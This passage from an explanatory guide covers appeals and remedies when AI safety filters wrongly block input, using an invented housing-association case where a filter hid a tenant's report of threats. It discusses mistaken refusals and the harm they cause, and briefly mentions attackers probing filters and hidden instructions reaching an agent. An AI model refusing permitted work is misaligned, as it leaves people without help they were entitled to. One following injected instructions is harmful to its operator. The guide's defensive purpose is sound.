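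The association is in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that permit more automated decisions but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest significant decisions. These rights matter less if an officer properly reviews each held email, because the decision is then no longer fully automated, but they would matter again if the review became a formality.

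### What AI providers offer

AI providers describe appeals mainly for action against accounts. If Google restricts someone's account for breaking its generative AI rules, they can appeal through a link in the notice.

OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service. Its *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company "may" notify people of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision, and that it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. The examples of enforcement include account restrictions, warnings and blocked search results, but not the refusal of an individual prompt.

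In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a developer describes trying to contest a refused prompt. A request for an artistic image had produced an error with an identification number and advice to contact OpenAI's help centre, but the developer could not find a contact form there. The support chatbot replied that there was no way to appeal through the developer interface, and that contact options might depend on the customer's plan. Another user suggested asking the chatbot for a human. This is one person's experience, and the chatbot may have been wrong about the procedure, but it shows that an identification number is of little use when the user cannot find anyone to send it to.

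Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks through a "Send feedback" option and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. TSPA calls this a disagreement report. Such a report can improve the filter, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the decision.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also lets people doing legitimate defensive work apply for fewer restrictions on its Opus models. The program suits a security company, which knows in advance that its work resembles an attack. But the program can't correct an earlier block, and a tenant whose forwarded scam email triggers a filter would have no reason to apply.

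Someone whose prompt is wrongly blocked can edit it or send it to a weaker model. That may be enough for a student with a biology question, but an operator with thousands of automated requests needs a better arrangement. Each month, it could send the provider the ID numbers of refusals that its staff consider mistaken. The contract could require the provider to review a sample, explain the result and report any change to the filter.

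### Paying for a refused request

To discourage probing, Anthropic charges for requests in three categories even if it refuses them before producing any output. The categories are biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. In other categories, a request refused at that stage is free but still counts towards the customer's limit on requests. If the refusal comes after the model has started to answer, the customer pays for the input and the partial output in every category.

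A mistaken refusal can therefore cost more than a successful request. Suppose the association submits 20 emails totaling 10,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. One tenant describes an infection, and the biology filter refuses the whole batch. The association pays for those 10,000 tokens, then for another 10,000 when a second model processes the emails. If its software also submits the emails one at a time to find the cause, it pays for them a third time. Anthropic's credit for fallbacks covers the extra cost of storing the conversation for reuse, but not the refused request.

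The charge is small for one batch and is a sensible deterrent, but it also means the provider earns money from some of its own mistakes. Anthropic says mistakes are few in these categories, but customers can't check this because the company doesn't publish the rates. An operator also can't fully avoid the charge by being careful, since a stranger may have written the text that caused it.

A fairer rule would refund the charge when a reviewer confirms that the refusal was wrong. Attackers would still pay, because a reviewer would reject their claims. To keep the review affordable, customers could submit a month's refusals in one claim, and the provider could check a random sample. If 40 percent of the sample were mistakes, the provider would refund 40 percent of the total charged for those refusals.

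### Correcting an agent's later steps

On a social network, restoring a post is most of the remedy. With an agent, restoring the content may not be enough, because the agent may have acted for weeks on incomplete information. The table continues the invented case of the tenant whose report of threats was filtered out on 6 March, under the association's original policy, and discovered on 27 March.

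| Date | What the agent did without the email | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Told the officer that nobody had reported threats | Rerun the summary with the email and mark the old one as wrong |
| 13 March | Closed the tenant's earlier noise complaint because no new message had arrived | Reopen it with its original date, so that the tenant keeps their place in the queue |
| 16 March | Reported no threats that week to the head of housing | Send a corrected figure |
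| 20 March | Wrote to the neighbour that there were no complaints on file | An officer decides whether and how to correct the letter |

The last correction needs a person because a new letter could reveal that the tenant had complained, putting them in more danger. Software engineers call a step that offsets an earlier one a compensating transaction. Such a step can reopen a complaint, but it can't make the neighbour forget a letter. An operator should decide in advance which of the agent's actions it can undo, which it can only follow with a correction, and which it can't repair. The agent should need a person's approval for actions in the last group.

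Staff can find the affected steps only if the records connect them. The log entry for the email shows that the filter removed it, but not that the agent relied on the resulting summary a week later. Each summary, letter and file change should list the earlier items the agent used. Otherwise, staff have to review everything the agent did about the tenant and the neighbour since 6 March.

#### Running the task again

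A rerun may fail for the same reason as the first attempt. The association's filter would remove the restored email again unless the officer's release exempted that message. The association may be unable to exempt a message from a provider's filter. Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse again, and after a fallback its system may still send the conversation directly to the weaker model. Staff should check which model answered, or deal with the email by hand.

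A rerun can also repeat actions that were correct. If the agent processed 19 other emails on 6 March and booked three repairs, rerunning the whole day could send three plumbers to homes where the boiler already works. The software should prepare the new results without acting on them, compare them with the old ones, and show an officer the differences.

#### People who relied on the result

The corrected summary has to reach everyone who used the old one, including the officer, the head of housing and any outside agency that received a report. Correcting the file on the server is not enough, because few people will reread a summary from three weeks ago. The message sent with it should state what changed and what the recipient may need to reconsider, such as a decision to cancel a visit.

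#### Refunds and compensation

A provider's refund goes to the operator, but the tenant may have paid for a new lock or nights in a hotel. The association should ask about these costs when it apologises, and pay those caused by the delay. It can settle its own claim against the provider separately, so the tenant doesn't have to wait for two companies to agree on who was responsible.

#### Similar cases

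A successful appeal is also evidence that the filtering rule may be too broad. If the filter mistook an email quoting a threat for an abusive one, it has probably made the same mistake with other emails. The rule's owner should test a narrower version, and staff should search earlier removals for similar errors.

Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews particular decisions and also makes recommendations about Meta's rules and procedures. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. A response does not necessarily lead to a change, so the association should record what it did about each recommendation.

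### Reviews that don't depend on a complaint

Appeals can't help most of the people affected by a silent filter. In the earlier example, 100 mistakes a month led to one complaint. Even if the association upheld that complaint, the other 99 people would receive nothing. The operator therefore has to start the review itself and treat each mistake it finds as a successful appeal.

Reading held emails on the day they arrive does this for new mistakes. For older ones, the association needs a look-back, in which staff reread past removals after one of the following events:

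- An appeal or a sample reveals a type of mistake that the filter may have repeated.
- The owner of a rule makes it narrower.
- Staff discover that a filter was broken or had the wrong settings.
- The monthly figures show that the filter makes more mistakes with one group's emails.

TSPA notes that platforms rarely recheck old decisions after a rule change because there are too many. The association keeps copies for 90 days, or about 360 emails. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 18 hours, and searching by rule first would shorten the work. A large operator could start with the removals that could have done the most damage.

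When staff find a mistake, they should contact the sender even if the matter now seems closed, because a tenant who stopped writing may have given up. If the copy of the email is gone, the log still shows who wrote and when, so the association can explain that it may have missed the message and ask whether the tenant still needs help.

Owners of skipped web pages are harder to compensate than users. The operator can correct the filter, rerun the affected searches and send users a new answer if the missing page changes it. The correction gives website owners another chance to reach future readers, but they usually get no remedy for the readers they have already lost.

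### The objections of cost and abuse

The number of requests an AI provider refuses is a better guide to the workload of appeals than the number it receives, although providers may object that they receive too many to offer appeals. The platforms in Maynard's analysis decided about a quarter of a million complaints a day, although not all of them have people review every complaint. Suppose an AI provider receives 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05 percent, or 50,000. If one refusal in 50 led to an appeal, there would be 1,000 appeals a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 50 hours, or the work of about seven people. More errors, more appeals or more difficult cases would increase the workload.

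The Reddit experiment suggests another way to reduce the work, since a five-minute form removed most of it. A form suits someone who wants the association to lift a permanent block on their address, but it is unsuitable for reports of violence because the person least able to complete it may need help most.

Automation can also sort appeals by urgency. TSPA warns against using it for most final decisions, because appeals exist to catch the errors of the original system. A model that reviewed its own decision with the same information would probably repeat the mistake.

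Abuse is a more serious problem, because an attacker could use appeals to learn about the filter or to persuade an officer to release an attack. The reviewer should therefore not reveal which words or rule triggered the decision. The officer also doesn't have to send the email back to the agent after a successful appeal. If the officer books the repair personally, an honest tenant gets the same result, and any hidden instructions never reach a system that could follow them.

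Repeated appeals give an attacker more chances. If a reviewer wrongly releases an attack 5 percent of the time, the attack has a 40 percent chance of getting through at least one of ten independent reviews. But allowing only one appeal would make an unfair rejection final. The association can allow a second appeal to a different person and require new information for any appeal after that.

The Digital Services Act lets platforms, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them on YouTube. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. Such limits are necessary, but the company decides which complaints are unfounded, and people whose content is repeatedly filtered by mistake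 will also complain often. The association should have a second person approve each suspension, and should never apply a suspension to reports of danger.

### The housing association's appeal procedure

Tenants can appeal by telephone, by email or at the office, and need to give only a name and an approximate date. They don't have to know that a filter exists. When a tenant says "I wrote to you and nobody answered", staff search the filter's log as well as the inbox, in case the message was filtered out.

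If the tenant mentions danger, an officer acts the same day, before anyone investigates the filter. For other appeals, someone who did not make the first decision reads the original email and replies within two working days. That person explains whether the association made a mistake, what it has done about it, and how to take the matter further. Tenants of housing associations in England can go to the Housing Ombudsman, a free service that can order a landlord to pay compensation. This is a stronger outside remedy than Appeals Centre Europe offers its users.

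In the invented case, an officer calls the tenant on 27 March. The neighbour has made two more threats since the first email, and the tenant has paid £140 for a stronger lock. The officer arranges a visit that afternoon, helps the tenant contact the police and reopens the noise complaint with its original date. The officer also discusses the letter of 20 March with the tenant and then decides not to correct it until the police have spoken to the neighbour. The association apologises, explains the filter's mistake, refunds the £140 and pays compensation for the three-week delay.

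The look-back finds eleven other emails from the previous 90 days in which the filter mistook a quoted threat for abuse. Eight of the tenants have since received help by phone, two no longer need it, and one had stopped writing because she thought the association was ignoring her. An officer visits her the next day. The association then adopts the policy of sending violent emails straight to an officer and adds the twelve cases, with names removed, to the messages it uses to test the filter.
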